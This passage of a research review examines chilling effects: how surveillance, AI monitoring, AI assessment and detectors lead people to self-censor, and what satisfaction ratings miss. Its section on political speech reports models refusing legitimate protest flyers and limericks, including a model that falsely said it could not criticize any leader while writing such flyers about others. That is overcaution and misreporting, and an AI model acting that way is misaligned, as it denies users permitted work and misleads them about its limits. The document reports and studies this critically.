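The surveillance reminder increased refusals to answer the three political questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of this increase came from the protest question, where refusals rose from 28.6% to about 32.6%. The increase was only marginally significant for the invasion question and not statistically significant for the sanctions question. The reminder had no effect on answers about working hours. Unlike a comfort score, a refusal is itself a form of holding back, though a survey is an unusual place to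 discuss politics.

Karpa's figures also illustrate how a chilling effect could distort an average. Among people who answered the question about the invasion, 36.7% of those who had read the ordinary instructions called it justified, compared with 39.9% of those who had read the reminder. About as many people called the invasion justified in both groups, but fewer in the reminder group said that it was not. An analyst who ignored the refusals might think that support had grown. The difference could be due to chance, and on the protest question the balance of opinion hardly changed, because people on both sides withheld answers.

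The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the assurance was too similar to the ordinary instructions. He can't tell which, and people in Kazakhstan may not have believed the assurance.

People may also approve of surveillance and still censor themselves. Karpa notes that approval of state surveillance and self-censorship are both high in China. In the World Values Survey, 60.6% of people in China said that the government should definitely or probably have the right to monitor all emails and other online communication, compared with 31.6% in Kazakhstan. Karpa suggests that approval may help people cope with the stress of being watched. Some may also say they approve because they are afraid. In either case, a developer could not treat approval of monitoring as evidence that nobody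 was holding back. However, the findings on approval and self-censorship come from separate studies, so they don't establish that the same people approved and stayed silent.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Festic and colleagues also summarize studies in which a chilling effect was weak or absent. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined Germany's NetzDG, a law against hate speech on social media that critics feared would also discourage lawful speech. They compared more than 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect, on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship.

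This is strong evidence against a large change on those pages, because it is based on what people wrote rather than what they remember. It is less informative about surveillance, because the law pressured social networks to remove posts and ordinary users may not have felt watched. Deleted comments are also ambiguous, since either the network or the author could have removed them.

In Hong Kong the threat was much greater. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 residents before and after a national security law took effect. They found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government were more afraid of the law, but this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. Some may have kept expressing their views by, for example, limiting who could see their posts. But the most frightened people may also have been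 unwilling to join the survey or answer candidly.

Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) tested whether teaching people about data collection makes them hold back. They gave 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about data collection or practical knowledge about protecting their privacy. Neither had a significant effect on behavior, and the students who had learned facts reported fewer chilling effects over time. In the Swiss experiment, by contrast, reading about dataveillance lowered people's comfort. The results may differ because a lesson can make data collection seem more predictable, while a news story about someone who could get into trouble makes it seem more threatening. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both to the same group.

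Penney describes an earlier experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert (2013) in which the risk that embarrassing information would appear online also had little effect. But participants could choose whether to accept that risk, so those who did may have been people who already behaved conventionally.

Small studies can easily miss effects of the size larger studies have found. Suppose Karpa had surveyed only 500 people, half of whom read the reminder. On a single question that 30% of people refuse to answer, the margin of error would have been about 8 percentage points in either direction, so an increase of 3 points would usually have gone undetected. This could explain some null results, but not the one from Germany, which was based on millions of comments.

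### How large, how long and for whom?

The experiments support the claim that reminding people of surveillance makes some of them slightly less willing to speak, search or answer questions. They measure the effect of one more reminder on people who already know that companies and governments collect data. The total effect of living with surveillance could be larger, but measuring it would require comparing these people with people who do not feel watched.

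People report holding back much more than the small average effect on traffic suggests. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, cited by Festic and colleagues, between 20% and 45% reported chilling effects, depending on the activity. The two findings can both be true, because total traffic hardly changes if many people each skip an occasional search. But people may also blame surveillance for avoiding things they would have avoided anyway.

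There is little evidence about how long the effect lasts. Participants in the Swiss experiment answered soon after reading each article, so the results concern an immediate reaction. Over the six weeks, they became more comfortable sharing opinions, by about 0.23 points in total, which is more than the drop after a single dataveillance article. They may have become used to the study. Over the same period, they became less comfortable disclosing personal information. Nobody has followed people long enough to find out whether the effects of repeated reminders accumulate.

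It is also unclear who is most affected. Women, older people and people with less education were less comfortable overall with sharing opinions and searching, but Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the reminders affected them more. For searching and disclosure, the statistical results were inconclusive about whether reactions to each reminder differed between these groups. So a developer who saw older users asking fewer sensitive questions couldn't conclude that surveillance was the reason.

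In Kazakhstan, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 percentage points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 among those who did not. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. But people who followed only domestic media were already more likely to refuse, so the reminder may have had less room to increase their refusals. Higher education made no significant difference.

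Chilling effects may also vary by country. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) studied digital advertising and found that these effects were more common in the United States than in the Netherlands and depended on how the advertiser collected the data. People also hold back for reasons other than surveillance. In a 2014 survey of 1,801 American adults about the Snowden disclosures, Hampton and colleagues found that people who thought they held a minority opinion were less willing to discuss the subject, even in person.

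People's reactions also differ in ways that age, gender and education do not explain. Festic and colleagues estimated that the effect of an article about dataveillance on comfort with sharing opinions ranged from about −0.50 points for some participants to +0.17 for others. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in six became more comfortable. The researchers suggest that some people assert their freedom when they feel it is threatened. A few such people would raise the average and make the others' reluctance harder to see.

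## Do people hold back when they talk to AI assistants?

Some people say they leave out details, take certain subjects to another chatbot, or worry about who might read their questions. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews, in which people describe their own behavior, often inaccurately.

A limited search found no study that measured both satisfaction and avoidance or self-censorship among users of the same commercial AI product. It therefore found no proof that good ratings hid a chilling effect in such a product, or that they did not. Developers have both the ratings and the chat logs, so they can look for one more easily than outside researchers can.

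### The closest experiment

The nearest thing to such a study is an online experiment reported in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025). In it, 127 people in the US chatted with a scripted chatbot on two days. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a companion that would remember, and on the second day it displayed the earlier chat. The chatbot asked about loneliness and broken relationships on one day and about hobbies on the other, in random order. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they had felt disclosing things and how much they had enjoyed the chat.

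| Conversation about loneliness | Chatbot that forgets | Chatbot that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day: comfort | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| On the first day: enjoyment | 5.09 | 4.88 |
| On the second day: comfort | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| On the second day: enjoyment | 4.77 | 5.70 |

People who discussed loneliness on the first day were significantly less comfortable with the chatbot that would remember, but they enjoyed it about as much. Their enjoyment ratings alone would not have revealed the discomfort.

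People who had talked about hobbies first enjoyed the remembering chatbot more when the subject turned to loneliness. This group had the highest enjoyment ratings in the experiment, yet some self-censorship still occurred. One person reported keeping some answers about relationships vague, and another left out names and anything else identifying. Leaving out names may have been sensible caution, and the group's average doesn't show how much these two people enjoyed the chat.

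Participants rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7 with both chatbots, but these ratings did not show whether they had held back. The questions were about whether what they had revealed was accurate, so someone who had left out a great deal could truthfully give a high rating. People wrote less about loneliness to the remembering chatbot, an average of 73 words compared with 86 to the other chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance.

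The experiment provides little evidence about avoidance, because the chatbot chose the topics and paid participants answered. The chats typically lasted three or four minutes. The two chatbots also differed in more than memory, since one presented itself as a companion, which some people may find intrusive in itself.

*Power of Words* (2025) also collected satisfaction ratings and studied disclosure. But it examined how a chatbot's way of talking can covertly draw out private information, so it looked at why people overshare rather than why they hold back.

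Self-censorship may also affect the conversations that researchers use to compare models. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence based on people's conversations with chatbots, acknowledges that some participants may have avoided topics or disclosed selectively, even though recruiters sought people willing to discuss sensitive subjects. Romantic relationships were the hardest topic for 10 of the 11 models, possibly in part because participants were more guarded about them and told the models less. The researchers could not check this because they did not ask participants how uncomfortable they had felt.

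### Logs, trackers and reports to the police

Users have some good reasons to be careful. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that if a reviewer has read a chat, companies can keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 popular chatbots and found that 15 shared conversation addresses or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services.

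Companies also report some users to the police. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The company gave no breakdown. It also gave no baseline, so readers could not tell whether the number was rising (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

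If such news stops someone from planning an attack with a chatbot, that is benign deterrence. The same news could also stop a crime novelist from asking about poisons, or someone frightened by violent thoughts from seeking help. Researchers can't tell from a count of referrals whether either has happened. They would need to know what people asked before and after the news.

A threat can deter only people who know of it or suspect it, and many users know little about what happens to their chats. DuckDuckGo, which runs a search engine and a chat service that it promotes as private, polled 1,944 American adults in June 2026 for its *Survey*. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement could subpoena AI chats, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Users may therefore be as open as they are partly because they don't know these facts. But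 people can also fear surveillance that doesn't exist, so low awareness doesn't prove that nobody holds back.

The most direct survey of what people withhold is *From Awareness to Practice*, which Gumusel, Yan and Otenen presented at a conference on usable security in February 2026. They asked 267 American chatbot users how comfortable they were disclosing personal data and which kinds they were most hesitant to share. Comfort was generally low. People were very cautious with credit card, social security and phone numbers, and more willing to share their preferences or facts about their relationships.

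Much of this is ordinary privacy management, since a chatbot seldom needs a credit card number to answer a question. Gumusel and colleagues took their list of data types, which includes items such as a favorite snack, from privacy studies of the early commercial internet. The list covers facts that people withhold, but it doesn't cover questions they decide not to ask. Marta's question about sick pay, for example, contains no number she would want to protect.

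Asking which information people are "most hesitant" to share also presupposes some hesitation. The researchers recruited through social media, friends and colleagues, so the results may not hold for Americans in general. They didn't ask how satisfied people were with the chatbots, so the results can't show whether withholding is related to ratings.

People who worry about privacy do not always hold back. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Yet the researchers describe a "stark disconnect" between users' concerns and their behavior, much like the one in the MIT experiment on digital wallets.

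Interviews give a better idea of what people fear. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study on sexual and reproductive health, nine participants worried that the government could access their conversations. They thought a user's location or certain keywords, such as those about abortion, might get a chat flagged as criminal. Other participants believed chatbots treated such conversations like any other, or with extra care.

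*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Some feared that a leak could damage their careers or relationships, but many felt that the benefits outweighed the risks. One lived in a rural area with few therapists and had had bad experiences with professional help. The interviews are evidence that worried people sometimes use chatbots anyway, but because they included only users, we can't estimate from them how many people avoid chatbots out of fear.

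One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health, used Claude almost exclusively for mental health and wellness, citing ChatGPT's reputation and what they saw as Anthropic's better data protection. High ratings could hide that someone avoids a product for one subject, as this participant did, but this is a single case, and the participant's rating of ChatGPT is unknown.

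### What users do after a refusal

Users might learn from a refusal not to ask again. In February 2026, Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested how 599 Americans reacted to refusals by AI systems (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026). Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with an AI response that was correct, false or a refusal. In some conditions, the system explained that it had refused because it had not found enough information or because the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

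| Refusals among the 18 responses | Reason given? | Participants | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 121 | – |
| 2 | No | 120 | 1.23 |
| 2 | Yes | 120 | 1.91 |
| 4 | No | 120 | 1.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 118 | 1.41 |

People disliked refusals even more than false answers, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but did not help significantly when they were frequent.

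At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 qualities, including trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five conditions, except among people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. With about 120 people in each condition, a difference of 0.2 points could easily have gone undetected, but a large one probably would not have.

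An overall rating can thus miss an experience that users clearly dislike. A developer who had only an end-of-session survey might have concluded that the refusals did no harm, but thumbs-down ratings on individual answers would have shown the problem.

However, Nahar and colleagues did not observe any later behavior. They asked whether participants intended to use the system in the future, but that was one of the 13 points in the overall rating. Participants could not rephrase a question, drop a subject or leave for a competitor, because the researchers had chosen all the questions. The refusals also cited a lack of reliable information, and the questions avoided politics and religion, so participants had little reason to feel accused or watched. People may react quite differently when a chatbot tells them that their question is dangerous.

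### From a model's silence to a user's

Models refuse some legitimate political requests, and they refuse more often for some countries than for others. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral or only praised its target.

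The requests came from Australia, where this criticism is legal. The gap varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of the others, while GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23% respectively. Local law does not fully explain the pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

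Calvert (2026) discusses these results under the title *Chilling Political Dissent*, but the Board tested only what models write. It sent the requests itself, through software interfaces rather than the apps people use, so the results can't show that any user has stopped asking for a flyer.

A model's explanation for a refusal could lead users to hold back other requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and in one reply it wrote that it could not criticize him or any other political leader in a protest flyer. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who believed the explanation might never ask for a flyer about Trump, although the model would have written one. That would be a loss to the user, but the logs would contain only the earlier refusal.

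That user would be chilled in the strict sense if they gave up for fear of being marked as a troublemaker, but not if they only wanted to avoid wasting time on another refusal. The Stoycheff experiment on cookie notices gives some reason to doubt that refusals alone cause fear, since a sign of content moderation irritated people without making them hold back. Users can also try another model, since Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or limericks.

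OpenAI's restrictions of October 2026 could affect both motives. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. A history student who gets a vague answer about a massacre may find the tool unhelpful. But if she knows that her recent chats affect the next answer and that OpenAI reports some users to the police, she may also worry about how the question makes her look. No study appears to have followed users after such a refusal to see which subjects they dropped.

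Some companies ask users, before they type anything, to hold back information. Google's Gemini displays a warning not to enter confidential information or anything users wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and IAPP praises the warning as candid. Following it may protect people from harm. But someone who took it literally might leave out symptoms needed for a useful answer about an illness, and could still rate the resulting vague answer as good enough.

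### What the assistant remembers

AI assistants with memory can retain a careless remark after the conversation ends. ChatGPT can save details about users without being asked, and screenshots in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) show OpenAI advising users not to enter anything they would not want remembered. OpenAI has also trained the model not to save sensitive details unless users ask it to, and users can view and delete what it has saved.

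*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them, though participants also thought memory could help build a relationship. Such a surprise might make people more guarded, or they might delete a few entries and carry on as before. Their satisfaction might not fall in either case, since memory also makes answers more useful.

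Turning off a chatbot's memory would not necessarily make people more open, particularly if they knew that the company still kept the logs. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. The AI boyfriend often forgot names and personal stories, and having to repeat them made the women feel less secure. They also discovered that automated systems monitored conversations they had thought were private.

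The order of topics may also matter. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, memory made people less comfortable talking about loneliness only when the chatbot asked about it first. Some participants said that talking about hobbies first had helped them open up. New users might therefore avoid sensitive topics at first and raise them later, in which case a developer who looked only at the first week would overestimate the lasting effect.

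### What colleagues might think

People may also hide that they use AI at all, because they expect colleagues to think them lazy or less skilled. Suppose a manager makes fun of staff who "let the machine do it". An employee might then draft reports with a chatbot on a private phone and use the company's chatbot only for travel expenses. The company would see little use for writing and high satisfaction with other uses, while the employee would still have AI help with writing and would have lost little except the features of the company's system.

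The evidence discussed so far doesn't show how common this workaround is. Gumusel and colleagues asked what people hide from chatbots, but not whether they hide their chatbot use from other people. The mental health users who feared for their careers were worried about what they had written, which is a different fear from being seen to use AI. The two fears would also need different remedies, since better privacy settings wouldn't stop a manager from mocking someone for using AI.

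### People also tell chatbots their secrets

There is considerable evidence that people are open with AI assistants. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone such as a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among self-described AI enthusiasts, the figure was 56%.

The 32% includes people who also told someone else. Someone who discussed a drinking problem with a chatbot and a spouse, but not with a doctor, would count. DuckDuckGo also has an interest in publicizing how much people confide in its competitors' products. But academic research also finds that people confide in chatbots. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the chats felt private and free of judgment. Experiments show that a chatbot's design also affects how much people reveal.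 *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), a randomized trial with 502 participants, tested chatbots with different instructions, including some designed to extract personal details.

People can be open with a chatbot about some things and hold back about others because a chat has two possible audiences. Embarrassing subjects are easier to discuss with a model because it will not gossip or think less of the user. But a person may read the record later, so it is riskier to discuss anything that could lead to job loss or prosecution. A lonely man may confide in a chatbot because he fears his friends' pity more than a company's logs. A woman in a state that bans abortion may take her question to a friend she trusts completely and keep it out of the chat. One participant in the Cox experiment, talking about hobbies, wondered "what risk could come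 from the world reading what book I like?"

Total disclosure can therefore rise while disclosure about one subject falls. Suppose users send a chatbot 500 messages a week about loneliness and 100 about abortion. If messages about loneliness increase by 20% and those about abortion fall by half, the total rises from 600 to 650. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that people had become more open. That would be true of most users, but not of the women who had stopped asking about abortion.

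The same person can also be open now and guarded later. Tech Policy Press's *The risks of the observer effect from being watched by AI* argues that people's willingness to confide could vanish once they believe someone is recording them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much under false assumptions. The study examines companies' privacy practices and does not measure how often either happens.

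In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% of people were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI. These people may pull back later, but discomfort is a weak predictor of behavior. Some would stop confiding, some would move to a service they trusted more, and others, like the rural chatbot user with few therapists nearby, might decide they had no better option.

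## What do people do when an AI system monitors or judges them?

Chatbot suppliers usually ask the user for a rating. But when an AI system monitors call center staff, screens job applicants or checks essays, the customer is an employer or a school, and the supplier may never survey the people the system judges. The customer can be satisfied while those people change what they do.

Suppose Marta's employer buys software that scores the tone of employees' emails. The personnel department chooses the software, reads its weekly reports and fills in the supplier's survey. Marta used to write bluntly when an invoice looked wrong, but she now softens her warnings to protect her score. The reports show friendlier emails, so the department gives the software 5 out of 5 without anyone asking Marta.

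Software that monitors or judges workers is common. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, not all of which use AI. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers who used the tools tended to like them. About 60% said their own decisions had improved, and they often reported higher job satisfaction too.

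Customers do recognize some harms. Nearly two-thirds of the managers using these tools had at least one concern, and 27% thought that workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. But managers can report only what they notice, and they would see Marta's softer emails as an improvement.

### Monitoring by AI and by people

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared reactions to AI and human monitoring in four experiments. In two of them, groups of students on Zoom calls invented themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that an AI was monitoring them and others that a research assistant was. The "AI" was a Zoom account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had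 five minutes to think up attractions alone.

In the first of these experiments, the assistant came in and spoke, while the supposed AI sent text. In the second, both groups received a written message, which removed this difference.

| Result | First Zoom experiment: AI | First Zoom experiment: human | Second Zoom experiment: AI | Second Zoom experiment: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 81 | 76 | 60 | 57 |
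| Ideas per student | 6.07 | 8.37 | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Share who criticized the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Sense of autonomy, 1 to 7 | Not measured | Not measured | 3.91 | 4.61 |

Students who believed that an AI was watching produced 27% fewer ideas in the first experiment and 20% fewer in the second, although the monitoring was supposed to get more ideas out of them. They may have censored themselves, keeping back ideas they feared the AI would misjudge, but they may also have been annoyed or distracted. Schlund and Zitek expected a loss of autonomy to explain the drop, yet students' sense of autonomy did not predict how many ideas they produced.

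Some students complained about the monitoring when asked an open-ended question about the study, so asking people can reveal objections to surveillance. But in the second experiment, 53 of the 60 students in the AI group did not criticize the monitoring. And because every student was monitored, the experiments can't show how many ideas students would have had without monitoring.

In the other two experiments, people recalled or imagined being monitored. In one, 107 people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person, and they reported a stronger wish to resist the AI, for instance by gaming or avoiding it (3.54 versus 2.93 out of 7). In the other, 814 people imagined working in a call center. When the monitoring was for evaluation, their intention to quit averaged 5.20 with an algorithm and 4.92 with a human, a gap that could be due to chance. When it was meant to help them improve,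 the averages were lower, at 4.34 with an algorithm and 4.55 with a human, and did not differ significantly.

Earlier research suggested the opposite, perhaps because the monitoring had a different purpose. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily from technology alone than from humans, because it felt less judgmental. Schlund and Zitek note that this work concerned settings closer to self-improvement. Their own experiments predate widely available chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people may have grown more used to AI since.

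### Paid work and job applications

Not all later experiments on related questions match the Zoom results. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. The workers knew that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade them, and that each caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture would earn a $1 bonus.

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than people who expected a human grader, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and took less time. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. On average, human graders gave their captions slightly higher marks than the other group's, and ChatGPT gave them lower marks. Among captions of equal length, both human graders and ChatGPT gave higher marks to the group that expected a human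 grader. A customer who measured output or skimmed the captions would probably have been happy with AI grading.

Pasting from another tool is a workaround if workers do it to satisfy a grader they don't respect. But the workers who expected a human grader may have been the ones who held back. Almog and colleagues suggest that people expect a human to disapprove of help from AI, so some of these workers may have avoided a tool that nobody had forbidden.

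Workers were also reluctant to admit using AI. Only 13 of the 208 said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-generated, and 29 predicted it would. Even then, only half of the 26 people who had pasted text into at least 18 captions predicted that they would be flagged.

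Job applicants may describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, in which those expecting an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one of the studies, people rated their approach to tasks on a 7-point scale of analytical thinking. The average rating was 5.42 among people who were not being assessed, 5.60 among those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 among those expecting an AI. Some of the adjustment is therefore ordinary self-presentation that also occurs with a human assessor, and AI assessment increased it.

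The pattern also appeared in a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, where 278 people applied to help plan an event. Applicants who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 on the scale, versus 4.02 for those who expected a human. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments.

Applicants who leave out their intuitive side are censoring themselves, though they seem to do it more because they guess it will help them get selected than because they are afraid. When participants first wrote down why their beliefs about the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. An employer who saw a strong list of analytical candidates might rate the software highly, although a hiring test is meant to show what applicants are really like. In one study, Goergen and colleagues calculated that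 with a cutoff of 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

Asking workers directly only partly solves the problem, because they can overlook a loss too. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players to craft iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft. After each of three rounds, a manager graded the player's skill and paid accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI manager that followed rules set by people paid 18. Players under this AI considered their treatment just as fair and were not significantly less motivated. Under a harsher AI that paid 11 cents, ratings of both fairness and motivation fell.

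Each player had only one manager and could not see what another manager would have paid. Dong and colleagues believe people also react less emotionally to a low grade from a machine, because they don't take it as disrespect. The players lost money rather than speech, so this was not a chilling effect.

Reactions in real workplaces are harder to observe, partly because workers hide them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites research on warehouse workers who play "work games" that subvert the metrics, a workaround that looks like compliance to a manager who checks only the metrics. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), by van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, used three rounds of surveys with 435 European online workers to study why they comply with, alter or resist algorithmic surveillance. Van Zoonen and colleagues argue that workers' responses depend in large part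 on whether they think the system takes their actions out of context. Surveys like this can reach people whom the customer never hears from, but they record only what workers say they do.

### Students and AI-text detectors

Many schools now check whether students' essays were written by AI. In a 2025 national survey reported by Fortune (2026), 43% of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 said they regularly used AI detectors. The same article cites a study of 14 detectors in which some wrongly flagged up to half of human-written texts, so even students who write their own essays have reason to fear being flagged.

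GovTech's *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI* describes a student at a private school in New York State who ran a paper he had written himself through a checker. It scored the paper as 38% AI, so he began swapping words for "less intelligent synonyms". Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes another student whose essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story scored 18%. The student traced the score to the word "devoid" and replaced it.

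Both students censored their own style, though the second may have given up only one word. Schools use detectors to deter students from handing in work they didn't write, so plainer English from honest students is a side effect. A teacher would see fewer flagged essays and could easily conclude that cheating had declined.

Simpler words may well lower a student's AI-detection score, but a student can't count on it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that outside science and technical subjects, long words and academic vocabulary went with higher AI scores. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with professionally edited versions. The same edits raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. Individual detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of human-written texts.

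Park and colleagues compared actual texts, but editors had made the changes for other reasons. The evidence here that students rewrite their work out of fear comes from personal accounts, which can't show how common this is. Researchers could survey many students about whether they do it, and compare their drafts to see whether their vocabulary changed.

Students who do use AI can avoid detection more effectively with a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to look human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that detectors caught less than 4% of AI-written texts run through one such program. The same detectors often flagged texts in which AI had only polished the language, which some schools allow. Detectors can therefore worry students who follow the rules more than students who set out to break them.

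Students can also drop a course. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a university instructor who used the detector Pangram writes that an unprecedented number of students dropped his courses in the first week, after he explained how he enforced his AI policy. That spring he also received his lowest student evaluations since 2019, even though the students who left in the first week probably didn't submit any.

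The instructor suspects that students found it too tempting to misuse AI and wanted to avoid a strictly policed course. If he is right, much of the dropout was the deterrence he intended. But some of those who left may have been honest students who feared a false accusation, and neither the dropout count nor the evaluations show who left for which reason.

Exam monitoring can also make students afraid to move. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who feared that software would mistake her movements for cheating: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." A university that looked only for suspicious movements would take her stillness as a sign that the monitoring worked.

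### Coded wording online

On social media, some people write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "seggs" instead of "sex", because they believe automated moderation will remove or hide a post with the ordinary word. This is often called algospeak. The substitutes work as long as readers understand them and the moderation software doesn't flag them, so people need new ones once the software starts flagging the old ones.

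Coded wording is a workaround because readers who know the code still get the message, though others may miss it. For example, someone who searches for posts about suicide after losing a friend may not find a support group that only writes "unalive". It would count as avoidance if the group stopped discussing suicide altogether.

If people replace forbidden words with code words, fewer posts would contain the forbidden words, which might please the platform's advertisers. Users accustomed to the code could still rate the app highly. Whether the platform wanted this result depends on who is writing. A rule against encouraging suicide is meant to stop harassers, not to silence support groups, but both can use the same code to get around it. People may also use codes for words the software would have allowed, so the codes are evidence of what people believe about moderation, not of how it works.

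### A dashboard that scores emotions

*Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people adjusted their wording in response to software's emotion scores. Participants replied to a social media comment that called abortion wrong in all circumstances. A dashboard showed one group how much anger, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness the software detected in their own drafts, and suggested how to make them more neutral. Another group saw the same analysis of the comment they were answering, and a third saw no analysis.

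Of the 36 people who saw their own emotions scored, 58.3% expressed appreciation for the system or the idea behind it. But some of the 36 felt censored, which nobody in the other dashboard group reported. One wrote that "it really just feels like I'm being censored", and another called the system "hectoring and judgmental". Su and colleagues found these complaints by asking open questions. A satisfaction survey that reported only the majority view would have missed them.

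One participant had written about abortion after rape. When the participant deleted the word "rape", the fear score dropped, although they had been stating a fact and were not afraid. The software looked for words associated with emotions, so it could not distinguish a statement of fact from an expression of fear. If the participant left the word out of the posted comment, this was self-censorship, and it removed the circumstance the argument was about. A paraphrase that readers understood would have been a workaround.

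The dashboard was meant to make comments calmer and less hateful. People who saw an analysis of the other person's emotions wrote comments with significantly lower hate speech scores. But people who saw their own emotions scored did not write calmer comments on average. Their comments scored 10.9% for anger, compared with 6.6% without a dashboard, and higher for sadness too, though these differences may be due to chance. Feeling censored therefore doesn't prove that someone has said less. The analysis also left out comments of 30 words or fewer, so it would have missed anyone who reacted by writing very little.

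### Imagined reactions to a privacy warning

A warning meant to help people speak safely can still make them hold back. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) tested designs for a tool that reads a draft post and estimates how many people the post could describe. The fewer there are, the easier it is to identify the author. The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about people who needed advice but feared being recognized, such as a woman whose former partner was harassing her. Each participant read three strips and wrote what happened after the character used the tool.

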